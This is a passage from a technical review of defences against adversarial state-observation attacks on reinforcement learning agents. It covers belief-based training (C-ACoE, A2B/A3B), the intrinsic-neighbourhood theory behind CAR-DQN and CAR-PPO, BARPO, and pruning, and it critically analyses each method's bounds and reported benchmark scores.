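If the agent knows that the car was far away a second ago, the same observation leaves only a 6% chance that the car is near. Going fast is then the best action, whereas braking is best in the first case. An agent without memory has to treat the two cases alike.

The belief summarises everything useful in the history, so a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. If the attacker is fixed and known, the agent can act optimally by computing its belief and choosing the best action for that belief. In practice the attacker is unknown, and a competent one would change its perturbations once the agent began to infer the true state despite them.

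### Why the best defence may need memory or randomness

Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show what changes when the attacker responds to the agent's policy. In each state the agent can stay or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving on from state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3. The attacker can make any state look like any other. (Their printed list of transitions contains slips, but the values they report fit this version.)

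With γ = 0.99 and no attack, the best policy has a value of 100 from every state. Under attack its value is 0, because the attacker can always show it a state that makes it take the wrong action. A policy that ignores the observation and tosses a coin has a value of 50 from every state, with or without an attack.

None of the eight deterministic policies without memory does as well as the coin toss in all three states. Always staying has a value of 0 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, always moving on has a value of about 33 from each, and the other six have a value of 0. No randomised policy without memory is best from every state either. To match the value of 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent would have to stay in those states whatever it sees. The attacker could then make state 1 look like state 2 or 3, and the agent would stay in state 1 and get no reward.

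Memory helps if the agent knows where it starts. From state 1, it can move once and then stay for ever, which is worth 100 and requires no observations. From state 3, the same plan leaves it in state 1, where it earns nothing. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses Zhang and colleagues' example to prove that even a policy with unlimited memory need not be best from every starting state.

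They therefore look for the best policy for a given distribution of starting states. They prove that this policy is the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Their algorithm splits each time step into a turn for the attacker, who picks the observation, and a turn for the agent, who picks the action. It then tightens upper and lower bounds on the value of the game until they nearly meet. The running time grows quickly with the number of steps. Solving random test games took 0.08 seconds with four steps, 52 seconds with eight and about 2,200 seconds with ten.

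Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved a short version of Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. At first the attacker could do no harm, because a fixed series of moves was optimal whatever the screen showed. They then had the game start from one of two similar frames, each equally likely. The game was worth 0.857 to the agent without an attacker, about 0.759 with an attacker when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both sides memory recovered about 59% of the loss caused by the attack.

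Giving both sides memory can also hurt the agent. In another of their games, which has two decisions, the agent's value fell from 0.25 to 0 because the attacker could choose its false observation based on the agent's first action.

An agent under observation attack can need memory even if it doesn't use a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an agent on a small grid that stores its exact policy in a table. An attacker can repeatedly send the agent into a trap by shifting its observed position by one square. Against the same attacker, a POMDP solver found a policy that depends on the history. The paper also reports that agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, were more robust than agents with ordinary networks.

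### Keeping a set of possible states

An agent that doesn't know the attacker's policy can still rule out some states. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) have the agent keep a set of possible true states without assigning them probabilities. The set expands after each action to include every state the agent could have reached, then shrinks after each observation to the states that also lie in N(z).

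This removes a weakness of CARRL, which ignores earlier observations. In the earlier example, the agent saw a gap of 15 metres and then 12. Based on the first observation, the true gap a second later could be 12 to 18 metres, and the second observation allows 10 to 14. Only gaps from 12 to 14 metres fit both, so the agent no longer has to prepare for a gap of 10.

Sun and Zheng's agent then chooses the action with the highest minimum value over the set of possible true states (maximin), both in training and in use. Computing the exact set is impractical when observations have many components, so a recurrent network uses the agent's history to generate several guesses at the true state. In a continuous grid world with an attack budget of 0.5, the agent scored 176 under PGD, against −53 for an undefended DQN and −100 for SA-DQN. It needed both maximin choice and the guesses, scoring −71 with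 maximin alone and 46 with the guesses alone.

For Atari games, their DP-DQN agent replaces the recurrent network with a diffusion model. In Pong, under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 15/255, the diffusion model alone scored 18.8, and adding maximin choice raised the score only to 19.3. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) had used history to produce a single corrected observation rather than a set of possible ones.

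The set doesn't assign probabilities to the states, so one very unlikely state can still determine the action. Sun and Zheng also leave open whether a strong attacker could manipulate the set itself.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, return to probabilities and use them to define a new training objective. Let V(z) be the value of the agent's policy if z is the true state and nobody attacks, and let U(b) be the value of the same policy under attack, averaged over the true states according to the belief b. The adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is

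V(z) − U(b).

This resembles the same-policy regret that RAD is designed to limit, because both use the agent's own value without an attack as the reference. The main difference is that the attacked value here depends on a belief about the true state.

ACoE is hard to minimise directly, so Belaire and colleagues replace it with cumulative ACoE, or C-ACoE:

δ(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γE[δ(z′, b′)],

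where a is the agent's action, R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) is the belief-weighted reward, and z′ and b′ are the next observation and belief under attack. In the driving table, the immediate term is 10 − (−1.2) = 11.2 for going fast, 2.8 for keeping speed and 0 for braking. RAD's objective, CCER, has the same form but uses the lowest reward in the neighbourhood instead of the average, and it follows an episode without attacks.

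Over an attacked episode, U is the sum of the belief-weighted rewards R(b, a), and δ is the sum of the differences R(z, a) − R(b, a). Adding U and δ gives the return that the agent would have earned if every observation had been true. C-ACoE is therefore this apparent return minus the expected real return, although the paper does not include this calculation. It is large when, for example, the agent appears to be cruising on an open road but is about to hit a lorry.

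### How much the theorem guarantees

Belaire and colleagues prove that C-ACoE differs from ACoE by a limited amount:

|V(z) − U(b) − δ(z, b)| ≤ γKΞ/(1 − γ).

K is the largest value of V in any state. Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the distribution of the next state if z is true and nobody attacks, and the distribution of the next observation if the agent holds belief b and the attack continues.

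They assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no state can be worth more than 100. With K = 100, the bound is 9,900Ξ. Both V and the apparent return U + δ lie between 0 and 100, so the error can't exceed 100 whatever Ξ is. The bound is therefore informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01, and it guarantees an error of at most 10 only if Ξ is about 0.001 or less.

Most of the test tasks are far from that. Suppose the car's motion is exactly predictable. If the observation were true, the car's next gap would be 12 metres, but the attacker will show 11. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1 and the bound is 9,900. The bound would still be 9,900 if the attacker showed 11.99 metres.

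Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. In their appendix they prove a second bound with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

|V(z) − U(b) − δ(z, b)| ≤ γL(ξ + ε)/(1 − γ).

L is the most that V can change per unit of change in the state. ξ limits how far apart the next-state distributions can be when the agent takes the same action in two states within ε of each other. With ε = ξ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 19.8L, which is informative if L is below about 5. L may be that small on an open road, but probably not close behind a lorry, where a small change in the gap separates a safe position from a crash.

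Neither bound reduces the gap between C-ACoE and ACoE, which arises because attacks change which states the agent reaches and what it observes next. A driving agent has some control over this gap, since it can choose roads where being briefly misled does not lead to danger, although Belaire and colleagues treat the gap as outside the agent's control.

### From the definition to δ-PPO and δ-DQN

The Bayesian update needs the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have. Belaire and colleagues therefore compute the belief from the current observation alone. C-ACoE then becomes a function of z, written δ(z), and satisfies a Bellman equation, so standard algorithms can minimise it. However, the agent gives up memory, from which it could have inferred whether the car was near a second ago.

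Minimising C-ACoE alone would make the agent too cautious, as with CCER, so both algorithms combine it with ordinary value, using a weight λ.

- δ-PPO estimates the C-ACoE that accumulates from each step to the end of the episode, δ̂. It replaces PPO's advantage A with A − λδ̂ and otherwise trains as usual. Belaire and colleagues tried an advantage-like version of δ̂ as well, but it did not improve performance.
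- δ-DQN trains one network for Q and another for δ, and takes the action with the highest Q(z, a) − λδ(z, a).

They set λ to 0.2. If the value and C-ACoE terms follow the same episodes, the combination amounts to maximising

E Σₜ γᵗ [(1 − λ)R(zₜ, aₜ) + λR(b(zₜ), aₜ)].

This mixture is the same as the one in RAD's combined objective, except that it uses the average reward instead of the lowest. In the driving table, going fast scores 10 − 11.2λ and keeping speed scores 7 − 2.8λ. The agent goes fast for any λ below about 0.36, so at λ = 0.2 it still acts as if the observation is correct.

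Belaire and colleagues say their method doesn't train against a specific attacker. If the training episodes contain no attacks, the learned δ follows ordinary episodes, as CCER does, and misses the same delayed harm, such as the drift towards the lorry.

### The A2B and A3B beliefs

Belaire and colleagues propose two ways to guess which true states could have produced z. Both assume that an attacker wants to change the agent's action as much as possible, and both measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

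Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) gives more weight to states in which the agent would have acted very differently:

b(s) ∝ exp KL(π(s) ‖ π(z)).

Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) also asks whether the attacker had something better to do. From each candidate state s, it runs a 50-step PGD attack to find the most disruptive observation ν(s), then compares the effect of z with the effect of ν(s):

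b(s) ∝ exp q(s), where q(s) = KL(π(z) ‖ π(s)) / KL(π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s)).

If z would have been a feeble attack from s, the attacker would probably have chosen something else, so s gets a low score.

Suppose an agent brakes with probability 0.1 when the car ahead looks far away, 0.3 when it looks a medium distance away and 0.9 when it looks near, and accelerates whenever it doesn't brake. The attacker can make any of the three distances look like any other, and the agent observes "far".

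| Candidate true state | Probability of braking | A2B exponent | A2B belief | A3B score | A3B belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.1 | 0 | 12.6% | 0 | 20.5% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.15 | 14.6% | 0.15 | 23.7% |
| Near | 0.9 | 1.76 | 72.8% | 1 | 55.7% |

The near car has the highest possible A3B score because "far" is the most disruptive observation an attacker could show in that state. A car at medium distance has a low score because showing "near" would have changed the agent's behaviour much more than showing "far".

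Both methods treat an accurate observation as the least likely explanation, a consequence of the formulas that Belaire and colleagues do not discuss. If nobody is attacking, the true state is z itself. The divergence between π(z) and itself is 0, and divergence is never negative, so z gets the lowest weight, tied with any other states where the policy is the same.

The other consequence, which applies only to A3B, is a limit on how much the weights can differ. If ν(s) is the most disruptive permitted observation, z can't be more disruptive, so q(s) lies between 0 and 1 and the weights lie between 1 and e (about 2.72). With ten sampled states, each state's probability must then be between 3.9% and 23.2%, compared with 10% under a uniform belief. Belaire and colleagues report that the PGD search finds the worst case in nearly every state, so the limit should usually apply. A2B has no such limit.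 For a robot with one joint, shifting the mean torque by three standard deviations gives a weight of about 90.

### What a Bayesian posterior would look like

A true posterior combines how likely each state was beforehand (the prior) with how likely the observation is in that state. A2B and A3B use neither the prior nor the probability that no attack is under way, so their formulas work more like a ranking of which states would be worth hiding for an attacker.

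To see how much this matters, suppose the car ahead is far 90% of the time, at a medium distance 8% of the time and near 2% of the time. When an attack occurs, the attacker shows the most disruptive observation, which is "far" if the car is near and "near" otherwise. The agent observes "far". If attacks affect 10% of observations, the car is near with probability

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.25%.

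The probability that the car is near is about 2% when half of all observations are attacked, 69% when 99% are attacked, and 100% when all are attacked. A3B gives 56% in every case. On its own, that belief would make the driving agent keep its speed both when attacks are rare and it should go fast, and when attacks are constant and it should brake.

The weight λ partly corrects this. With λ = 0.2, the training objective puts 80% of the weight on the observed state and spreads the other 20% according to A3B. The combined weights are 84% for far, 5% for medium and 11% for near. λ therefore acts as a rough prior probability that an attack is under way, but it is fixed, so it doesn't rise after a strange run of observations.

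### Scores against myopic and long-horizon attackers

The scores are better than one would expect given these flaws. The table gives results for PPO agents on the robot tasks. Each cell lists the nominal score, then the scores under the MAD, PGD and PA-AD attacks. Protected's scores are those with full adaptation.

| Task | A2B | A3B | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 / 4,855 / 4,722 / 4,393 | 5,538 / 4,986 / 5,110 / 4,478 | 7,095 / 4,792 / 4,680 / 4,411 |
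| Walker2d | 4,760 / 4,636 / 4,708 / 3,997 | 5,341 / 5,025 / 5,292 / 4,931 | 6,319 / 5,148 / 4,720 / 5,803 |
| Hopper | 3,710 / 3,240 / 3,299 / 2,441 | 3,766 / 3,370 / 3,465 / 2,580 | 3,652 / 2,512 / 2,221 / 2,896 |
| Ant | 5,511 / 3,824 / 4,102 / 2,821 | 5,580 / 4,071 / 4,418 / 3,205 | 5,769 / 4,440 / 4,228 / 4,312 |

On HalfCheetah, A3B scored 4% less than the undefended agent without an attack. It kept 90% of its score under MAD, 92% under PGD and 81% under PA-AD. The undefended agent's score fell below zero under PGD and PA-AD.

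A3B's lead over other defences that don't adapt after training was smaller against the long-horizon attacker on some tasks. Under PA-AD it scored 6% more than the better of RAD and WocaR on HalfCheetah, 7% more on Hopper, 15% more on Ant and 27% more on Walker2d. A2B's lead was at most 4%. Belaire and colleagues also report that their agents held up better than others as the critical point and strategically timed attacks grew stronger.

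The A3B agent's largest gain in the Atari games was in RoadRunner, where it scored 41,001 under MAD and 42,645 under PGD, while RAD's DQN agent scored 29,090 and 27,150. In BankHeist, A3B scored 1,230 under MAD, more than RAD's DQN agent (1,170) but less than the RAD-PPO agent from the earlier work (1,301). In the driving tasks, A3B scored 14.9 when merging, both with and without attacks, and 23.2 on the highway under MAD, compared with 23.8 without an attack.

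A3B's score of 20.8 under MAD in Pong is harder to explain, because the game's rare rewards give C-ACoE as little to learn from as they gave CCER. Something else in the training probably contributed to that score.

### Comparison with Protected

Under the PA-AD attack, Protected outscored A3B by 872 points on Walker2d, 316 on Hopper and 1,107 on Ant. A3B led by 67 points on HalfCheetah, far less than the spread of Protected's scores (±718). Liu and colleagues print two Walker2d scores for Protected, and if the lower one (4,239) is correct, A3B leads on Walker2d too.

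Against the myopic attacks, A3B beat Protected in six of the eight comparisons and lost on Walker2d and Ant under MAD. Belaire and colleagues' statement that their methods beat Protected everywhere except on Ant is therefore not quite right, although the 123-point difference on Walker2d is well within the spread.

They argue that the fair comparison is with Protected before it has adapted. Before adaptation, A3B was ahead under PA-AD on all four tasks, by 2,147 points on HalfCheetah but only 102 on Ant. After ten episodes of adaptation, Protected was ahead on all four, though by only 44 points on HalfCheetah.

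Some of Protected's scores differ between tables in Belaire and colleagues' paper. On HalfCheetah under MAD, one table gives Protected 4,551 without adaptation, another gives the same score and spread after ten episodes, and a third gives 3,997 without adaptation and 5,296 after ten episodes. If 5,296 is correct, Protected needs only ten episodes to beat A3B on that task under MAD as well.

This affects a test with larger attack budgets, which uses the 4,551 figure for Protected. When the MAD budget rose from 0.15 to 0.3 on HalfCheetah, A3B's score fell from 4,986 to 3,896 and Protected's fell from 4,551 to 2,410. A3B coped fairly well with perturbations three times as large as the 0.1 neighbourhood it trained with. How it compares with an adapted Protected agent is less clear.

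### Which parts of the method matter

Belaire and colleagues trained A3B agents on HalfCheetah with different values of λ.

| λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal score | 5,620 | 5,538 | 4,994 | 4,286 |
| Score under MAD | 4,897 | 4,986 | 4,731 | 4,021 |
| Points lost to the attack | 723 | 552 | 263 | 265 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the nominal score (without an attack) by 82 points and raises the score under MAD by 89. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers both scores, by 1,252 and 965 points respectively. The attack then reduces the score by less, but mainly because the nominal score is already lower. As with same-policy regret, an agent can reduce ACoE by doing worse when nobody attacks. Belaire and colleagues' conclusion that small changes in λ don't matter holds between 0.19 and 0.21, but choosing 0.3 would lower the nominal score by a tenth.

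The number of sampled states had little effect on the score. Agents trained with two samples scored 5,521 without an attack and 4,981 under MAD, almost the same as agents trained with ten. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the exponential weights, which favour extreme values. That explanation fits A2B better than A3B, because A3B's weights differ by a factor of at most e when the surrogate attack is optimal.

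Another possible explanation is that HalfCheetah's reward, for a given action, rises roughly linearly with forward speed. Under a uniform belief, the effects of speeds above and below the observed one cancel out, so the average reward is about the same as the observed reward. C-ACoE would then be close to zero however many states the program samples, and only the modest unevenness in A3B's weights would influence training.

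Belaire and colleagues do not report results for an agent trained with uniform weights, which would show how much the belief contributes. They say the Kullback–Leibler divergence worked better than alternatives such as the distance between states or the minimum reward, but they do not give the alternatives' scores.

They tested memory by giving an A3B agent an LSTM and a belief over two time steps. Under MAD, its score rose from 4,986 to 5,002 on HalfCheetah and from 3,370 to 3,411 on Hopper. The highway score rose from 24.2 to 25.2, but the paper elsewhere reports 23.2 for the agent that scored 24.2, so the gain is no larger than the discrepancy. Each extra step of history also multiplies the number of state combinations.

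Memory mattered much more for Protected than for A3B. Without its history, Protected scored 2,241 on HalfCheetah and 2,198 on Hopper under MAD. The difference may arise because Protected's network can learn what to remember, while A3B's longer belief still ignores the transition probabilities that made the earlier observation of a near car informative.

No independent replication of the A3B results seems to have appeared since the paper was published in 2025, though one could easily have been missed. Andam and colleagues did not include A3B among the methods they tested against 2,328 learned attackers. A3B's scores under PA-AD come from Belaire and colleagues' own attackers, and a wider search might find more damaging attackers.

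## Whether reward and robustness must conflict

Most defences lower the nominal score at least slightly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that this loss is avoidable in most tasks, because the policy that earns the most reward without an attack also earns the most under attack. Ordinary training aims for that policy, yet it produces agents that lose every game of Pong under a tiny perturbation. They attribute this to ordinary training getting close to the optimal policy only on average, which leaves cases where the agent falls short for an attacker to find.

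### The intrinsic neighbourhood

Let Q_opt(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and V_opt(s) the highest of these values. The intrinsic neighbourhood of s is the set of permitted observations that call for the same action as s:

B_int(s) = {z in B(s) : the best action by Q_opt is the same in z and s}.

Suppose a car should brake at any gap below 11 metres and accelerate at any larger gap, and the attacker can change the observed gap by up to 2 metres. If the true gap is 10 metres, the attacker can show any gap from 8 to 12 metres, but the intrinsic neighbourhood stops at 11. If the true gap is 5 metres, the attacker's range and the intrinsic neighbourhood both run from 3 to 7 metres.

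Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that the sets are identical in every state, and called this the consistency assumption of policy. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the attacker to observations in B_int(s), and call the resulting problem an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). They prove that in an ISA-MDP the ordinary optimal policy also has the highest value against its strongest attacker, from every starting state.

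The attacker can never change the optimal policy's action, so that policy still earns V_opt(s) under attack. Any other policy under attack behaves like some ordinary policy without an attack, so it earns at most V_opt(s). The published proof is longer and shows that Q_opt solves a Bellman equation with a worst-case next action.

It is less clear how often the assumption fails. Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or of a point where Q_opt jumps and the best action changes. They give the volume of these states as roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of components in the state. Their proof of this rate requires smooth values and a finite number of tied states, but two actions usually tie along a whole line or surface. Suppose a state has two components, a gap and a speed, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.05. A single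 tied state would make 1% of the state space exceptional, while a line of ties straight across it would make 10% exceptional. A car may also spend much of its time in these exceptional states, because following a lorry means staying near the gap at which braking becomes necessary.

The assumption is most plausible for Atari games at small perturbation budgets. Moving Pong's ball by one pixel changes some pixel values by far more than 1/255, so a perturbed frame rarely matches another possible game position. Li and colleagues show perturbed frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the best action is unchanged.

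The theorem does not strictly apply to robots, because it assumes a finite number of actions. A robot's best torque usually differs slightly between any two states, so the attacker in an ISA-MDP would have almost no false states to show the robot.

### Two nearby states that need different actions

Suppose the near and far cars from the maximin example are equally likely, and the attacker can make either look like the other. Going fast earns 10 if the car is far and −10 if it is near. Keeping speed earns 7 if the car is far and 2 if it is near, and braking earns 3 in both cases. The table gives average rewards for four policies that use only the current observation.

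| Action on seeing "far" | Action on seeing "near" | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast | Brake | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Go fast | Keep speed | 6 | −1.5 |
| Keep speed | Brake | 5 | 2.5 |
| Keep speed | Keep speed | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first policy is optimal without an attacker, but it scores lowest under attack. No policy can guarantee more than 4.5, because an attacker who always shows "far" gives the agent no information, and keeping speed then has the highest average reward. To guarantee 4.5, the agent has to give up 2 points of nominal score. Further training cannot change this, because only earlier observations could supply the missing information.

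An ISA-MDP rules this example out because the two states need different actions, so the attacker isn't allowed to make one look like the other. The first policy therefore keeps its 6.5 points. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover a real attacker with a large enough perturbation budget to disguise the car.

Ambiguity does less harm where nearby states have similar values. Suppose Q_opt changes by at most L per unit change in the state. On seeing z, the optimal policy takes the best action for z. In the true state s, that action is worth at least V_opt(z) − Lε, which is at least V_opt(s) − 2Lε. By the performance difference lemma, no attacker can then take more than

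2Lε/(1 − γ)

from the optimal policy's return. This calculation does not require nearby states to share a best action, and it also covers continuous actions. It supports the optimistic view for tasks with smooth values, but not for a car close behind a lorry, where L is large.

### Why the largest error matters

If the optimal policy is often robust, the fragility of trained agents must come from the difference between their networks and Q_opt. A network can be almost exact on average and still be vulnerable everywhere. Suppose the gap to a lorry ranges from 0 to 100 metres and an attacker can shift the observed gap by up to 1 metre. The network's values are exact except in strips 1 centimetre wide, one every 2 metres, where they are wrong by 20 and the wrong action has the highest value. The strips cover 0.5% of the range, so the average error is 0.1 and the agent drives almost perfectly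 when it isn't attacked. But every gap is within a metre of a strip, so the attacker can always cause the wrong action.

Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in at least one task however small the average error is, even if the errors are squared or raised to any higher finite power before averaging. If instead the largest error is δ, the network can rank a worse action first only where the best action leads by at most 2δ. In their example task, the share of vulnerable states is then about 2ε plus a term proportional to δ.

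Q_opt is unknown, so training can't measure the network's distance from it. Training instead uses the Bellman error, the gap between the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and the estimate Q(s, a). If the Bellman error, averaged over possible next states, is at most e for every state and action, a standard result puts the network within e/(1 − γ) of Q_opt everywhere. A Bellman error that is only small on average across states and actions gives no such guarantee. The papers' terms "infinity-error" and "infinity measurement error" come from the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value of a function.

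The resulting algorithm, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error in two ways. For each stored step, it searches the permitted observations of s for the one with the largest error

|r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(z, a)|.

It then weights the steps in each batch in proportion to exp(error/λ). With λ = 1, steps with errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 get weights of 11%, 16% and 73%. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and an infinite λ gives a plain average.

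The agents in the table below trained with a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives the nominal score, then the scores under a ten-step PGD attack with budgets of 1/255 and 5/255. The CAR-DQN agents used output bounds for the search.

| Game | DQN, no defence | RADIAL-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 / −20.8 | 21 / 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 / 0 | 33.1 / 33.3 / 29.0 | 33.2 / 33.2 / 27.6 |
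| BankHeist | 1,317 / 22 / 0 | 1,342 / 1,342 / 1,093 | 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,191 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 / 0 / 0 | 46,224 / 45,990 / 23,248 | 49,398 / 49,456 / 15,592 |

At the perturbation budget used in training, CAR-DQN lost almost no reward under attack, and its nominal score was close to or above the undefended agent's. RADIAL did almost as well, so these results are stronger evidence that reward and robustness are compatible than that CAR-DQN is the better defence. The defended agents started from a trained DQN and received another 4.5 million steps of training, which may explain part of their higher nominal scores in RoadRunner. Li and colleagues tested the Atari agents only with myopic attacks.

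The CAR-DQN experiments also suggest that the search for nearby observations matters more than how the errors are weighted. Agents trained on ordinary average Bellman error, apparently without that search, scored −21 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner under PGD. When CAR-DQN kept the search but used a plain average over the batch, it scored 20.7 in Pong and 36,760 in RoadRunner. Weighting the errors with λ = 1 raised those scores to 21 and 48,230, while using only the largest error gave 24,540 in RoadRunner. The search pulls the values of all permitted observations of a state towards the same target, so in practice CAR-DQN closely resembles a consistency penalty.

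CAR-PPO applies the same idea to policies. At every step, it searches for the permitted observation that makes PPO's objective worst, gives the largest losses the most weight, and adds the weighted loss to the ordinary PPO loss. Each cell in the next table gives the nominal score and the lowest score under six attacks: random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The third column shows whichever of SA, RADIAL and WocaR had the highest worst-case score.

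| Task (budget) | PPO, no defence | Best rival | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | SA: 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,711 / 1,652 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,622 / 336 | WocaR: 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,755 / 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | WocaR: 4,723 / 2,270 | 5,053 / 4,860 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | RADIAL: 4,358 / 2,364 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO matched the undefended agent's score when neither was attacked, and kept 96% of its score in the worst case. But the results depend heavily on the value of λ, which the theory does not determine. On Walker2d, the worst-case score was 1,098 with λ = 10, 4,303 with λ = 100 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000.

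### Why robust training still loses reward in practice

The same research group later looked at why most robust training falls short of this. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares two training goals. Standard policy optimisation maximises the return without an attack, while adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO) maximises the return against the strongest attacker, as the maximin methods do. In an ISA-MDP both goals have the same best policy, so perfect training would give the same result either way.

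In real training, however, ARPO scored less than ordinary PPO when there was no attack: 32% less on Hopper, 55% less on Walker2d, 72% less on HalfCheetah and 68% less on Ant. Its worst-case scores were higher than PPO's but still low. On Hopper, its worst-case score was 1,001, about what an agent would earn by standing still.

Li and colleagues measure robustness as the percentage of the nominal score that an agent loses under attack. ARPO does very well by this measure on Ant, losing 3%. The worst-case score is more informative, because a robot that never moves would also lose very little and so do well by this measure, as it would by same-policy regret.

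Their explanation concerns how training searches for a policy. All possible policies can be pictured as a landscape, with height representing return. Gradient training climbs until no small step leads higher, so it may stop on a low peak. ARPO lowers each policy by the return an attacker could remove, which turns fragile policies into valleys. For example, a cautious policy might earn 30 with or without an attack, a faster one 50 but only 10 under attack, and a skilled one 80 but 75 under attack. If training has to pass through these policies in order, standard training climbs from 30 to 50 to 80. ARPO would have to drop from 30 to 10 before reaching 75, so it stops at 30.

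The group demonstrates this in a problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of starting policies end up at a poor robust policy. They also prove that in some ISA-MDPs, only one policy connects two parts of the set of robust policies. Neither result shows that the landscape for a simulated robot has the same shape.

The paper's remedy, BARPO, trains the agent against a weaker attacker. Like MAD, this attacker picks the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, rather than the one that minimises return. The agent then maximises its return under those perturbations. The full method adds the ordinary PPO objective, which the paper calls guidance.

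A theorem in the paper links larger changes in action to larger losses of value, but only for perturbations produced by gradient descent on value. It does not establish that the largest change in action does much harm, and MAD's 3% effect on an undefended Walker2d agent shows that it may not. However, the method uses a weaker attacker deliberately, because it leaves shallower valleys.

Each cell below gives the nominal score and the lowest score under the same six attacks.

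| Task | ARPO | BARPO with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The most informative comparison is between ARPO and BARPO without guidance, because they differ only in the attacker. BARPO's worst-case score was higher than ARPO's by 4% on Hopper, 173% on Walker2d, 209% on HalfCheetah and 61% on Ant. ARPO is designed to maximise this kind of score, so its training failed to find policies that were much better by its own standard. Either a rugged optimisation landscape or a training attacker weaker than intended would explain this.

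BARPO beat SA, RADIAL and WocaR on worst-case score in all four tasks. The paper does not compare it with CAR-PPO, an earlier method from the same group. In the earlier paper, CAR-PPO had higher worst-case scores than BARPO on every task, with the same budgets and types of attack.

### What pruning can and cannot guarantee

Another way to make a network less sensitive is to remove some of its weights. This is called pruning, and engineers normally use it to make networks smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, start from Zhang and colleagues' limit on how much value an attacker can remove. They show that

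V(s) − V*(s) ≤ αcΛε,

where V*(s) is again the agent's value against the optimal attacker and α is Zhang and colleagues' constant. The constant c depends on how the policy draws its actions. Λ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, computed by multiplying a measure of the size of the weights in each layer. Setting a weight to zero can never increase any of these measures, so it can never increase the bound.

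The title is therefore true of this bound when the network's other weights stay fixed, but not of the agent's actual robustness. Suppose two neurons each copy an input x, and the output is 5 times the first minus 4 times the second. The output then changes by 1 for each unit of x. If pruning removes the −4, the output changes by 5, which makes the network five times as sensitive. But Λ falls from 9.1 to 7.1, because its calculation does not include the cancellation between the two weights.

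The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, Hopper's budget of 0.075 and a torque spread of 0.5, it is about 1,200MΛ, where M is the largest absolute reward for one step. No attacker can lower the discounted return by more than 200M, so the bound is informative only if Λ is below about 0.17. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that further training can enlarge the weights again.

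They also derive a limit on regret under attack, measured against the return of any comparison policy without an attack. The limit is the sum of the unpruned agent's regret without an attack, the reward lost by pruning, and the bound above. More pruning increases the second term and reduces the third, so a moderate amount may work best.

Their experiments broadly support this. They gradually pruned PPO agents during training on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with five training runs per setting, and compared them with an unpruned agent trained with the SA penalty. Removing 30–50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% on HalfCheetah, gave the best balance between reward and robustness. At these pruning levels, scores under attack were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the unpruned agent. Removing the smallest weights worked most reliably.

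On Walker2d, robustness collapsed once pruning exceeded 50%, which contradicts the paper's title if it is read as a claim about measured scores. Gains were smaller and less consistent under the attack that searches for the lowest V(z). The experiments did not include the SA-RL or PA-AD attacks. Pedley and colleagues chose the best amount of pruning from the same scores they report, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

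### Three sources of the trade-off

A defended agent can lose nominal score for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the attacker can make states ambiguous, training can fail to find a better policy, or the defence can assume too strong an attacker.

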